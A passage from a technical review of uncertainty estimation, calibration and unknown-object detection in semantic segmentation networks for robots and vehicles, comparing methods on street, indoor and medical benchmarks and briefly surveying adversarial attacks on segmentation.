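where σ² is a constant for noise. The method then approximates how this variance carries through softmax, and gives each label its own uncertainty. It leaves out any uncertainty in the earlier layers, where the features come from. Goan and Fookes also judged their uncertainty maps only by looking at examples, so their work is better evidence about speed than about the quality of the warnings.

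### Which method gives the best warning?

Landgraf and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same network. Instead of a full ensemble, they used a sub-ensemble, in which ten output heads share one encoder, the large part of the network that extracts features. They counted a pixel as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image, then checked how many wrongly labelled pixels were counted as uncertain.

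| Method | Time per street image | Wrong pixels caught, streets | Wrong pixels caught, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from one pass | 59 ms | 76% | 81% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 81% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 656 ms | 80% | 77% |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | 315 ms | 92% | 80% |
| Evidential network | 73 ms | 51% | 75% |

Because the median divides the pixels in half, a random score would catch about 50% of the errors. On street scenes, the evidential network did hardly any better than chance. The sub-ensemble was clearly the best, but it took more than five times as long as a single pass and lowered the mean IoU by about two points. On indoor scenes, where all the networks segmented poorly, plain entropy did best. The test is lenient, since a robot that treated half of every image as doubtful would barely move.

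Smith and Ferrie's larger study gives little reason to expect any one method to be best. They tried 39 configurations, including combinations of methods, with three backbones (the feature-extracting parts of a network) on real and simulated street scenes. Compared with a single pass of the same network, the results ranged from gains of around 75% to losses of about 100%, and no pairing of dataset and backbone brought a repeatable improvement. They suggest starting with the single-pass baseline in a setting where mistakes aren't critical.

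### Run times on robot hardware

Landgraf and colleagues timed their methods on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that few robots could carry. Goan and Fookes used a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer made for robots and vehicles. On street scenes, the Bayesian last layer slowed their fastest network, PIDNet, from 84.3 to 69.4 frames a second, adding 2.6 milliseconds per frame. The frame rate fell by 9% to 40% across nearly all their networks and datasets. One network apparently became faster when they added uncertainty estimation, but its frame rate matches another network's to three decimal places, so it is probably a copying error.

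*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports newer figures from the Jetson AGX Orin, the Xavier's successor. Its network labels terrain and calculates confidence from cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. It processes 99 frames a second, or about 10 milliseconds per frame, including the confidence calculation. Two conventional segmentation networks processed 43 and 62 frames a second on the same computer. These timings cover only the networks, on images of 320 by 512 pixels, with the rest of the robot's software switched off.

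A network for a construction-site robot gives an idea of how long repeated passes would take. In *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs via Failure-Mode-Aware Fusion* (2026), one pass takes 23 milliseconds on the Orin, without any estimate of uncertainty. The robot updates its map every 100 milliseconds, and the full mapping process already occasionally exceeds that limit. If each extra pass took as long as the first, an ensemble of five would take 116 milliseconds, eight dropout passes 185 and ten passes 232. A processor with spare capacity could run some of them in parallel, so the true times might be lower.

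A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 35 centimetres in 232 milliseconds, which is probably acceptable. A car at 20 metres a second covers 4.6 metres in that time. On current robot computers, single-pass methods are therefore practical at full camera speed, while an ensemble suits a slow robot, a small network or an occasional second check.

### From pixels to a single score

To decide whether to trust an image, a system has to pool the uncertainties of all its pixels into one score. Suppose that a distant person fills 1,000 pixels of a 640-by-480 image with a normalised entropy of 0.9 and that every other pixel has 0.05. Common pooling rules give very different results:

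| Rule | Score | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 0.053 | Small areas of high uncertainty |
| Highest average in any 10-by-10 patch | 0.90 | Whether there is one such patch or fifty |
| Average of pixels above 0.5 | 0.90 | How many pixels are above 0.5 |
| Average of the most uncertain 1% | 0.33 | How much of the image is irrelevant background |

Without the person's 1,000 highly uncertain pixels, the overall average would be 0.050, so they barely change it. A light haze that raised the uncertainty of every background pixel to 0.06 would have a larger effect. The threshold score can even fall when uncertainty rises. If another 1,000 pixels go from 0.4 to 0.6, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.75 because the average now includes them. If the camera software crops away half the image, all of it background, the score from the top 1% rises from 0.33 to 0.60, although nothing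 about the person has changed.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling rules on ten cases of unfamiliar images. The plain average, the usual choice, was close to random guessing in six of them. Rules that first average within each predicted label did better, as did a combined method that learns which scores are normal for familiar images and looks for unusual combinations. No rule was best everywhere. For example, the threshold rule was among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images but did well at finding badly segmented ones.

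Eight of the ten cases used medical or microscope images, one used images of crops and weeds, and one used street scenes. In the street case, a network trained on video-game images had to segment real photographs, and the plain average did fairly well. That change affects the entire image. The average is a poor guide when only a small part of the image is affected, as in the example of the distant person or when a single strange object appears on an otherwise ordinary road.

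Averaging uncertainty within each predicted label can hide a missed hazard. If the network labels the person "road", the average for "road" includes the person's 1,000 uncertain pixels along with every other pixel given that label. With 100,000 "road" pixels in total, the average uncertainty is still only 0.059.

A robot planning a path also needs to know where the uncertainty is, so it makes more sense to pool uncertainty over an object or a strip of ground than over the whole image. The pooled score then depends on the object's size, because uncertainty concentrates along outlines. Suppose that edge pixels have an uncertainty of 0.8 and interior pixels 0.1. A person who appears as a rectangle 20 pixels wide and 50 high has 136 edge pixels out of 1,000, and an average uncertainty of 0.20. The same person five times farther away is 4 pixels wide and 10 high, with 24 edge pixels out of 40,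 and an average of 0.52. Summing instead of averaging reverses the bias, giving the near person a score of 195 and the far one 21. With either score, whether an object crosses a fixed threshold would depend partly on its distance, so engineers would need to set separate thresholds for different object sizes.

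## Do the reported uncertainties match real error rates?

A rule such as "slow down if the probability of a person is above 5%" works as intended only if a person is present in roughly 5 of every 100 cases where the network gives a probability of 5%. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the pixels it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have the correct label.

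To check this, engineers run the network on images that people have labelled, sort the pixels into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram. The points of a perfectly calibrated network lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the pixels:

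ECE = sum over bins of (pixels in the bin / all pixels) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 10,000 pixels in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 500 | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 60% to 90% | 1,500 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Above 90% | 8,000 | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 1.6 |

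The ECE is 0.5 + 3.0 + 1.6, or 5.1 percentage points. This network is overconfident in every bin, but an underconfident one with gaps of the same size would have the same ECE.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose that labels with 80% confidence are right 90% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night. In a test with equal numbers of day and night pixels, these labels are right 80% of the time overall, so the gap between confidence and accuracy disappears. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, prove that improving the calibration of two groups of images separately can even make the ECE of the combined set worse. A test for a robot that works day and night should therefore report day and night results separately.

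### Why training leads to overconfidence

The training penalty, usually called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability *p*. Its slope with respect to that label's score is *p* − 1, which is negative for any *p* below 1, so training keeps pushing the score up even when the network is already right with 99% confidence.

Once a network labels nearly all its training pixels correctly, it can reduce the penalty further by making all its scores larger. Doubling the scores for the delivery robot's doubtful pixel from 2.0, 1.8 and 0 to 4.0, 3.6 and 0 raises the probability of "road" from 0.51 to 0.59, although the network has learned nothing new about roads. On new images the network makes more mistakes than it did in training, but its scores are just as large.

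### Temperature scaling

If the scores are too large, a simple remedy is to divide them all by the same number. Guo and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name temperature scaling. With a score z for each label and a temperature T, the formula is:

probability of a label = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all labels)

Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled images that it did not train on. For one pixel, the penalty is

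log(sum of exp(z / T)) − (score of the correct label) / T

and its derivative with respect to 1/T is

(sum of probability × score over all labels) − (score of the correct label)

At the best T, this difference averages zero over the calibration pixels, so the correct labels have the average score one would expect if the probabilities were right. An overconfident network puts almost all the probability on the label with the highest score, which makes the expected score too high. Raising T moves probability to labels with lower scores until the two averages match. A single T can't correct every part of the reliability diagram, so confidence and accuracy may still differ in some bins.

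For the robot's confident road pixel, which has scores of 6, 1 and 0, the effect is:

| Temperature | Road | Person | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.073 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.662 | 0.190 | 0.148 |

"Road" is always the more probable label, because the ratio of its probability to that of "person" is exp((6 − 1) / T), which is greater than 1 for any positive T. Temperature scaling preserves the order of any two labels in the same way, so it never changes which label is most probable, and mean IoU stays the same. A planner that receives only the most probable labels does not benefit from it. But under the 5% rule, a temperature of 2 would make the robot slow down for this pixel.

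Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, tested the method on Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes from European cities. They used an ensemble of five networks and chose the temperature from just 50 images. The ECE fell from 4.4 to 1.1 points. They also tried matrix scaling, which mixes the scores of different labels and can change which label scores highest. It changed the label of 3.8% of pixels. About half of those changes made a correct label wrong, and fewer than a third corrected a mistake.

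### Calibration is not ranking

A network can be well calibrated and still not show which pixels are wrong. If it gives every pixel 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong pixels have the same confidence. Conversely, a network that gives 99% confidence to every correct pixel and 98% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, even though every pixel given 98% confidence is wrong.

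The 2024 BRAVO challenge covered both properties. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams tested segmentation networks on degraded street scenes and unknown objects. One measure of ranking was the chance that a randomly chosen correct pixel has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) report in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* that the best score on this measure was 92.6%, from an ensemble with an ECE of 38.6 points. One of their own networks scored 92.3% with an ECE of only 1.7 points.

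Whether a threshold needs calibrated uncertainties or only well-ranked ones depends on how engineers choose it. They need calibration if they set the threshold by weighing the harm of different mistakes. Suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The robot should then stop whenever the probability of a hit exceeds 0.1%, but this rule fails if the true probability is 2% when the network reports 0.1%. If engineers adjust the threshold on labelled images until it catches, say, 95% of the wrong pixels, its numerical value doesn't matter, and they need only a good ranking, in which wrong pixels tend to get higher uncertainty than correct ones. But that threshold is reliable only in conditions like those in the labelled images. If the ranking is poor, a threshold that catches most errors will also flag most correct pixels, and temperature scaling will hardly help.

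### What an average over all pixels hides

Suppose a network labels 20,000 pixels "road" with 95% confidence. Of these, 19,000 show road and the other 1,000 show a distant person. The accuracy is 95%, so this bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE), even though the network missed the whole person with high confidence.

Rare classes have little influence on the ECE, as on pixel accuracy, because they contain few pixels. Kirscher and colleagues also tested brain scans, which are mostly background and contain very little tumour. Temperature scaling cut the ECE on these scans from 34.0 to 0.5 points. But the error rose from 8.7 to 14.6 points on a version of the measure that gives every confidence bin equal weight, however few pixels it contains.

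Calibration is also worse near the boundaries between objects in the image. On the street scenes, a version of the ECE that gives more weight to pixels near a boundary was 6.9 points after temperature scaling, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary ECE. Distant objects are small and consist largely of boundary pixels, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how far to trust a label on a faraway pedestrian.

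The ECE doesn't check small probabilities, since it uses only the confidence of the winning label. At the robot's confident road pixel, it compares the 0.991 for "road" with how often such pixels show road, but doesn't use the 0.007 for "person". Engineers can check "person" separately, but they need a lot of data. If a probability of 0.1% is accurate, about ten of 10,000 independent cases will be people. The pixels of one image aren't independent, because a network that misses a person tends to miss many of that person's pixels. The usual Cityscapes test has only 500 images, so it provides little evidence about probabilities this small.

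### New cities and bad weather

De Jorge and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes, whose images show daytime scenes in mostly good weather, and tested them in places and conditions absent from the training data. The table gives the ranges for four networks, each trained in two ways.

| Test images | Mean IoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| European cities, good weather | 76% to 82% | 0.7 to 1.9 points |
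| Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts | 57% to 66% | 4.1 to 6.5 points |
| Fog, rain, snow and night | 47% to 63% | 18.4 to 21.4 points |

In bad conditions, the networks' stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 20 points on average. The networks made many more mistakes without becoming correspondingly less confident. The newer designs in the study, from around 2021 and 2022, kept more of their segmentation accuracy than older ones but weren't clearly better calibrated.

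Temperature scaling with European images helped on other European images but made little difference on images from elsewhere. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *DA-Cal* that using a single temperature assumes all images come from the same distribution. A temperature that corrects a network's overconfidence on a clear day is too low for fog, where the same scores come with more errors.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried local temperature scaling, in which a small extra network chooses a temperature for each pixel. Even when trained only on European images, it was clearly the best of their methods in bad weather, and it also improved the ranking of right and wrong pixels there. Adding images from India and from bad weather to its training further improved calibration in those conditions but worsened it in the original cities.

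Kirscher and colleagues found the same weakness in newer tests, though it was less severe. They damaged the street images with strong noise, blur, glare, compression or artificial fog and kept the scaling temperature from the clean images. The ensemble's ECE was 6.2 points, better than the 8.7 without correction but more than five times the 1.1 on clean images. On another version of the ensemble, local temperature scaling had only a small advantage, with 6.3 points against 7.1.

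### Testing a pretrained foundation model

The networks in the 2023 study started from fairly modest pretraining. Engineers now often start from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images. Landgraf and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on a network built from one of these, the Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM2). They attached a standard decoder called DPT to SAM2's encoder to turn its features into labels, then trained the combination for 100 passes through each of two datasets. These were Cityscapes, a set of street images with 19 labels, and NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with 40 labels and only 795 training images. They also tested the Cityscapes networks on Cityscapes images with artificial rain or fog, using the most difficult setting of each.

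The calibration comparison covered the same five options as the timing tests. The dropout rate was 20%. Test-time augmentation included vertical flips, which gave the best results even though an upside-down street can make a network needlessly uncertain.

This table gives the ECE in percentage points, with the mean IoU in brackets:

| Method | Clear streets | Rooms | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
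| Single pass | 0.95 (76.6%) | 16.80 (43.6%) | 5.09 (46.7%) | 3.09 (54.0%) |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 (76.8%) | 3.01 (43.6%) | 0.84 (49.0%) | 7.46 (56.5%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.30 (76.1%) | 13.15 (38.2%) | 5.33 (49.4%) | 5.67 (54.5%) |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65 (74.4%) | 11.21 (39.1%) | 7.07 (45.7%) | 4.82 (51.1%) |
| Evidential network | 4.97 (70.8%) | 7.13 (37.9%) | 12.24 (40.9%) | 14.26 (51.0%) |

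No method was well calibrated in all conditions. Test-time augmentation was the best in rain but the second worst in fog. The sub-ensemble had the lowest calibration error on clear streets, but in rain and fog its error was higher than that of a single pass with no uncertainty method. An engineer who chose a method by its calibration in good weather would therefore have picked one that made calibration worse in rain and fog.

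Ranking gives a different order. The next table extends the median-entropy test from clear weather to rain and fog and adds the share of the remaining "certain" pixels that were correct.

| Method | Wrong pixels caught, rain | Wrong pixels caught, fog | Certain pixels correct: clear streets | Rooms | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81% | 80% | 93% | 82% | 93% | 90% |
| Test-time augmentation | 84% | 77% | 94% | 80% | 93% | 88% |
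| Monte Carlo dropout | 78% | 81% | 94% | 78% | 92% | 90% |
| Sub-ensemble | 83% | 89% | 97% | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| Evidential network | 75% | 67% | 84% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

In fog, the single pass had the lowest calibration error, but the sub-ensemble caught 89% of the wrong pixels, compared with 80% for the single pass. In the rooms, the single pass was the worst calibrated of the five methods but the best at ranking pixels by how likely they were to be wrong. The sub-ensemble looks like the best choice for streets if the threshold is tuned on labelled images and the robot has time for the extra computation. Its probabilities would still need correcting before a planner could weigh them against the harm a collision would cause.

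Rain harmed calibration much less here than bad weather did in the 2023 study by de Jorge and colleagues. The weakest network in their table had a mean IoU of 46.7% in bad conditions and an ECE of 19.6 points. SAM2 with a single pass had the same mean IoU in rain, but an ECE of only 5.1 points. SAM2's pretraining may explain part of the difference. However, the rain was artificial and the streets were similar to those in the training images, whereas the 2023 study used real weather and included night scenes.

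### Are larger pretrained models better calibrated?

Landgraf and colleagues give calibration figures only for the smallest version of SAM2, so they don't settle whether the larger versions' uncertainties match their real error rates. They state that the larger versions followed the same trends, but give no numbers. The largest version segmented much better than the smallest, with a mean IoU of 82.4% against 76.6% on clear streets and 55.5% against 43.6% in rooms.

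Kerssies and colleagues compared different sizes of DINOv2, another family of pretrained networks, on the BRAVO images. From the smallest to the largest, the ECE was 2.5, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.8 points, without temperature scaling. This is weak evidence that size helps, because a small network with far less pretraining also scored 1.7, despite a mean IoU of only 44.9%. When they gave the largest DINOv2 a more elaborate decoder, its mean IoU rose slightly, but its ECE rose from 1.8 to 5.0. They could not explain why their simpler networks had such low calibration errors. These figures exclude pixels covered by unknown objects, for which no label on the list would be right.

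In the 2023 study by de Jorge and colleagues, pretraining on a version of ImageNet about ten times larger than the usual one made almost no difference to calibration. The ECE in bad weather went from 19.0 to 20.1 points for one network and from 19.5 to 19.6 for another. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) separates size from pretraining more directly, but for networks that classify whole images. It reports that calibration tended to get worse as networks trained from scratch grew, and that the gains of a pretrained network came from its pretraining, not its size.

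The kind of pretraining may also affect calibration, and not always as expected. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared networks pretrained on satellite images with general-purpose ones on satellite tasks. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in accuracy on clean images. When the researchers degraded the images, the satellite-pretrained networks had the larger calibration error in all 15 combinations of damage and severity, and they tended to be overconfident. The groups also differed in design and size, so pretraining may not be the cause. The study also found that calibration on clean images poorly predicted calibration on degraded ones, so a team that plans to run a robot in fog needs labelled images of fog to check its calibration in those conditions.

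## Which mistakes does the uncertainty fail to reveal?

Engineers can check a network's calibration in fog by labelling images of fog, but they can't collect images of everything a robot might meet. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) describes a segmentation network that had no tigers in its training images and labelled a tiger in a street scene "person" with high confidence. That mistake might do little harm, since a robot should keep away from both. But if a network labels an unknown object "road" with the same confidence, a rule that slows the robot at uncertain pixels won't slow it there.

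### Why softmax can't answer "none of these"

As with the horse-drawn cart, softmax has to share all the probability among the labels on its list. It also discards the evidence that none of them matched well, because its result depends only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 14 from every score of the delivery robot's confident road pixel leaves the probabilities unchanged:

| Pixel | Scores (road, person, pavement) | Softmax probabilities |
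|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 |
| Object unlike any label | −8, −13, −14 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 |

The entropy is also the same for both pixels. A monitor could use the highest raw score instead, which here falls from 6 to −8, but real networks often give unfamiliar objects high scores. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and a method based on raw scores all did poorly on images of unknown objects.

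Engineers could also add a "none of these" label, but the network would need training examples for it, and no set of examples can represent everything the other labels leave out. Blum and colleagues tried this, using the parts of Cityscapes images that fit none of the standard labels as examples. The network's mean IoU on ordinary street scenes fell from 80.3% to 70.4%.

### The Fishyscapes test

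Nobody can label an image with the correct uncertainty, so Blum and colleagues test whether a method gives higher uncertainty to objects that were absent from its training images, a task called anomaly segmentation. For one set of 1,000 test images, they pasted cows, sofas, boats and other objects into Cityscapes scenes. For another, they planned to paste in new objects from the web every three months. The third, Lost & Found, has 275 real photographs, mostly of small objects lying on the road. Entrants to the benchmark submit a program and never receive the test images, so they can't train a network to recognise those particular objects.

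The benchmark has two main measures. The first sets the threshold so that it catches 95% of the pixels on unknown objects, then reports what share of ordinary pixels it also flags. This is a false-alarm rate for pixels, not for needless stops. The second is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to unknown objects, and the measure averages it over thresholds from strict to lenient. These were the first results on Lost & Found:

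| Method | Average precision | Ordinary pixels flagged at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.3% | 95.0% |
| Highest softmax probability | 1.8% | 44.8% |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 44.8% |
| Mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout | 9.8% | 38.5% |
| "None of these" label | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| Density of features from several layers | 4.7% | 24.4% |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3% | 47.4% |

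When set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, softmax confidence also flagged almost half of the other pixels, and even the best method flagged more than a fifth. Methods can rank very differently on average precision and on these false alarms. The Dirichlet network had by far the highest average precision but flagged more ordinary pixels than softmax confidence did.

Pasted objects can make a test too easy. On the web images of March 2019, one version of the feature-density method had an average precision of 78.9% and flagged 9.3% of ordinary pixels. Blum and colleagues blended the objects into the June images more carefully, with motion blur and better-matched colours. Average precision fell to 41.9%, and the method flagged 47.1% of ordinary pixels. They conclude that the method is sensitive to visual appearance. It had probably been responding partly to traces of the pasting, which real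 hazards don't have.

### Real photographs and whole objects

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its anomaly test has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 kinds of object that the Cityscapes labels don't cover. Its obstacle test has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some of these images were taken at night or in snow. Only the road area counts towards the obstacle test score.

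They also count whole objects, because a few large ones can dominate a pixel score. To flag regions, they use the threshold that best balances precision against the share of unknown pixels caught. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged area, measured much like IoU, is above 25%. A flagged region counts as spurious if no more than 25% of it lies on a real obstacle. The obstacle images contain 388 objects.

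| Method | Ordinary pixels flagged at 95% caught, anomalies | Same, obstacles | Obstacles missed | Spurious regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 72.0% | 16.6% | 255 | 1,494 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.5% | 50.6% | 351 | 2,782 |
| Ensemble | 91.1% | 77.2% | 335 | 3,758 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.0% | 13.1% | 293 | 1,101 |
| Image resynthesis | 25.9% | 4.7% | 286 | 743 |
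| Training on outliers | 15.0% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 |

The ensemble scored only slightly better than random on the anomaly images, although Kahl and colleagues had found ensembles the most dependable choice across their tasks. Its members may all have made the same mistake. Mahalanobis distance relies on the statistics of the training images, and Chan and colleagues explain that such methods work less well when the scene itself looks unfamiliar. An unusual road surface can then stand out as much as an obstacle.

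Training on outliers, which shows the network extra objects from outside its list, scores almost perfectly on the obstacle images by the pixel measure, with only 0.8% of clear road flagged. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged pixels are still wrong, because obstacles are rare. In an image of a million pixels with the test's average proportions, about 1,200 pixels show an obstacle and 391,000 show clear road. Catching 95% of the obstacle pixels gives 1,140 correct flags, and flagging 0.8% of the clear road gives about 3,100 false ones. Plain softmax gives about 65,000 false flags.

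At the threshold used for counting objects, the same method still missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, or 35%. Some of these obstacles may have had a few flagged pixels, which could be enough to make a cautiously programmed robot slow down. Chan and colleagues found that all the methods had trouble with small objects.

### The best scores in 2026

The best methods in the original comparison had an average precision of about 85% on both the anomaly test and the obstacle test. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, now lists best scores of 93.75% and 95.29%, respectively.

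Neither figure determines how many false alarms a method raises when it catches nearly all the unknown objects. Suppose a method finds 93% of the unknown pixels in the anomaly test without a false alarm, but ranks the other 7% as the most ordinary pixels in the images. Its average precision would be about 94%, yet to catch 95% of the unknown pixels it would have to flag nearly every pixel. Real methods are unlikely to separate the pixels this cleanly, and newer ones probably flag fewer ordinary pixels than the 15.0% and 0.8% of 2021. But Wizwand doesn't list the false-alarm rates a safety engineer would need alongside its top scores.

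The object scores are further from perfect. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reports combined scores of 48.7 for anomalies and 70.1 for obstacles out of 100, which would mean no missed objects and no spurious regions. Outlier training scored 34.5 and 54.2 on Chan and colleagues' version of this measure in 2021. The older methods based on confidence or distance scored below 15 and 12 in the 2026 comparison.

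Researchers have also made the tests more demanding. *SAFe* (2026) still measures the share of ordinary pixels flagged when a method catches 95% of unknown ones, but it also measures the share of unknown pixels caught when the method is allowed to flag 5% of ordinary ones. The second measure helps an engineer who knows how many false alarms a robot can tolerate. The study also checks whether a method separates individual unknown objects, and how well it labels the known parts of a scene while flagging the unknown ones. Chan and colleagues warn that no score on their benchmark can certify a system for the real world, because the images come nowhere near covering every possible anomaly.

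### A doubtful outline and a missing object

Besides making confident errors on unknown objects, a network can confidently miss an object from a class it was trained to recognise. Entropy often does little to reveal these misses, because it tends to be highest along the outlines of objects the network has already found. It can then indicate where a detected person might end, but not whether the pixels labelled "road" contain a second person.

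In the earlier example of a person 20 pixels wide and 50 high, the uncertainties added up to 195. If the network misses that person completely and gives all 1,000 pixels the background uncertainty of 0.05, the total is only 50. A monitor that adds up uncertainty would react more strongly to the person the network found than to the one it missed.

Pixel probabilities also don't determine how likely it is that an object is present. Suppose each of the 1,000 pixels has a 0.7% probability of "person". If the pixels were independent, the chance that at least one showed a person would be 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. If they all belonged to the same object, so that all or none of them showed a person, the chance would be 0.7%. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so the second figure is usually closer to the truth, but the probabilities for single pixels don't include how strongly the pixels are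 related.

Medical imaging offers some of the clearest evidence, because several experts can mark the same scan and can disagree about whether something is there as well as about its shape. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) describes a collection of chest scans annotated by four experienced radiologists. Of the 2,669 spots that at least one radiologist marked as a lung nodule of 3 millimetres or more, all four marked only 928, about a third. If a network is uncertain only in a thin ring around each nodule it predicts, its uncertainty does not reflect any doubt about whether the nodule exists.

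*Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound Images with Conformal Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) shows such a ring. It uses conformal prediction, which uses labelled images to set the width of an uncertain zone so that the zone allows for errors at a chosen rate. In the example image, the uncertain pixels follow the nodule's outline and the interior is marked as certain. The study calls this the desired behaviour, which is reasonable if the nodule is there and the network has found all of it.

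Adding a margin around a predicted region can stop being useful when the network misses a separate region. *Beyond morphological dilation* (Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, 2026) examines conformal methods that expand the predicted outline of a tumour until it covers the true one. When a tumour has several separate parts and the network misses one, the outline may have to grow across a large part of the scan to reach it. The result still meets its formal target but is no longer useful. A robot would have the same problem if it detected a person on the left of the road but missed another on the right, because a margin around the first person would have to cover most of the road to include the second.

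Uncertainty can also miss errors inside an object. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) compares three methods on ultrasound images of children's hearts, with infants as the unfamiliar group. All three segmented about equally well. In one infant's image, the uncertainty of a method called PHiSeg formed a narrow line around the predicted border, and its correlation with the errors was only 0.07. The correlation was 0.44 for an ensemble, which still missed many of the error-prone regions, and 0.62 for the study's own method. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that uncertainty did little better than chance at identifying pixels where two human observers disagreed.

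A network can also be uncertain about what it misses. In *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026), a network learned from several experts' annotations. Most of the lesion pixels it missed had high entropy, with a median close to the maximum, while correctly labelled pixels were mostly near zero. Training on experts' disagreements may help produce this uncertainty. However, the median over pixels could be high even if the network confidently missed a few entire lesions.

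Nobody has shown that these medical findings carry over to robots. Kendall and Gal found high aleatoric uncertainty along outlines in street scenes, and nothing about the mechanism is specific to medicine. But a robot usually sees an object many times from different distances, while the medical studies mostly evaluate a single scan or frame. To test this on robots, researchers would need to count the people that a network missed completely and check how many of them it had marked as uncertain at any point before the robot reached them.

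### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can also cause confident errors. Blum and colleagues note that softmax confidence is sensitive to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. Metzen and colleagues showed in 2017 that adding a pattern a person would hardly notice to digital street images could make a segmentation network erase pedestrians from its output while leaving most of the scene unchanged.

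Attacks on digital images require access to the data between the camera and the network. Physical attacks, such as printed patterns placed in the scene, don't need that access, but they have to work at different distances and angles and in changing light. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested both kinds on driving scenes in 2022. They found the physical patterns notably less effective and questioned how much of a practical threat such patterns pose to segmentation in cars. This is reassuring, but stronger patterns than the ones they tested may exist.

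An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate itself. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attack on an image classifier could leave every label unchanged, and so go unnoticed in an accuracy test, yet make the network more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In 2023 Ledda and colleagues also manipulated the uncertainty of segmentation networks, whether or not the labels were correct. An attacker could lower a robot's uncertainty so that it fails to slow down when it should, or raise the uncertainty so that the robot stays still.

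Uncertainty can help detect attacks that don't take it into account. Maag and Fischer found that entropy behaves differently on clean and manipulated street images, and used the difference to recognise several types of attack on segmentation. An attacker who knows about such a check is harder to stop. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting manipulated images, including one based on dropout uncertainty, by designing their attacks with the detector in mind. They tested classifiers on small images, but Ledda and colleagues also describe uncertainty checks as easy to bypass for an attacker who aims to lower the uncertainty. A detection rate measured against attacks that ignore the detector is therefore weak evidence of security.

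### Outlier training, separate detectors and a second sensor

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups the remedies for unknown objects by whether they require retraining the segmentation network, training on outliers, or training an extra network. Outlier training was the best method overall in Chan and colleagues' comparison. It trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels for outlier objects, which raises the entropy of its predictions.

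The benefit of outlier training depends on the test images. On the Lost & Found validation images from Fishyscapes, the same outlier-trained method had to flag 37.7% of ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones, hardly better than plain softmax at 40.5%. Mahalanobis distance, which had done badly on the anomaly images, flagged only 8.7%. Outlier training still had much higher average precision than Mahalanobis distance here, 44.3% against 32.9%. It evidently ranked many of the unknown objects well and a few very badly. A team would therefore need to test it on objects and places unlike those in the extra training images.

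A separate detector can use signs other than low confidence. In image resynthesis, a second network generates an image of the scene from the predicted labels, and a third compares it with the original. If the first network has labelled a tree stump "road", the generated image shows bare road there, and the mismatch reveals the error. A related method fills in patches of road from their surroundings and flags whatever looks different. It missed 79 of the 388 obstacles, the fewest in the comparison, but produced 580 spurious regions. These methods need extra computation, and a shadow or a repaired strip of asphalt can also look different from the road around it.

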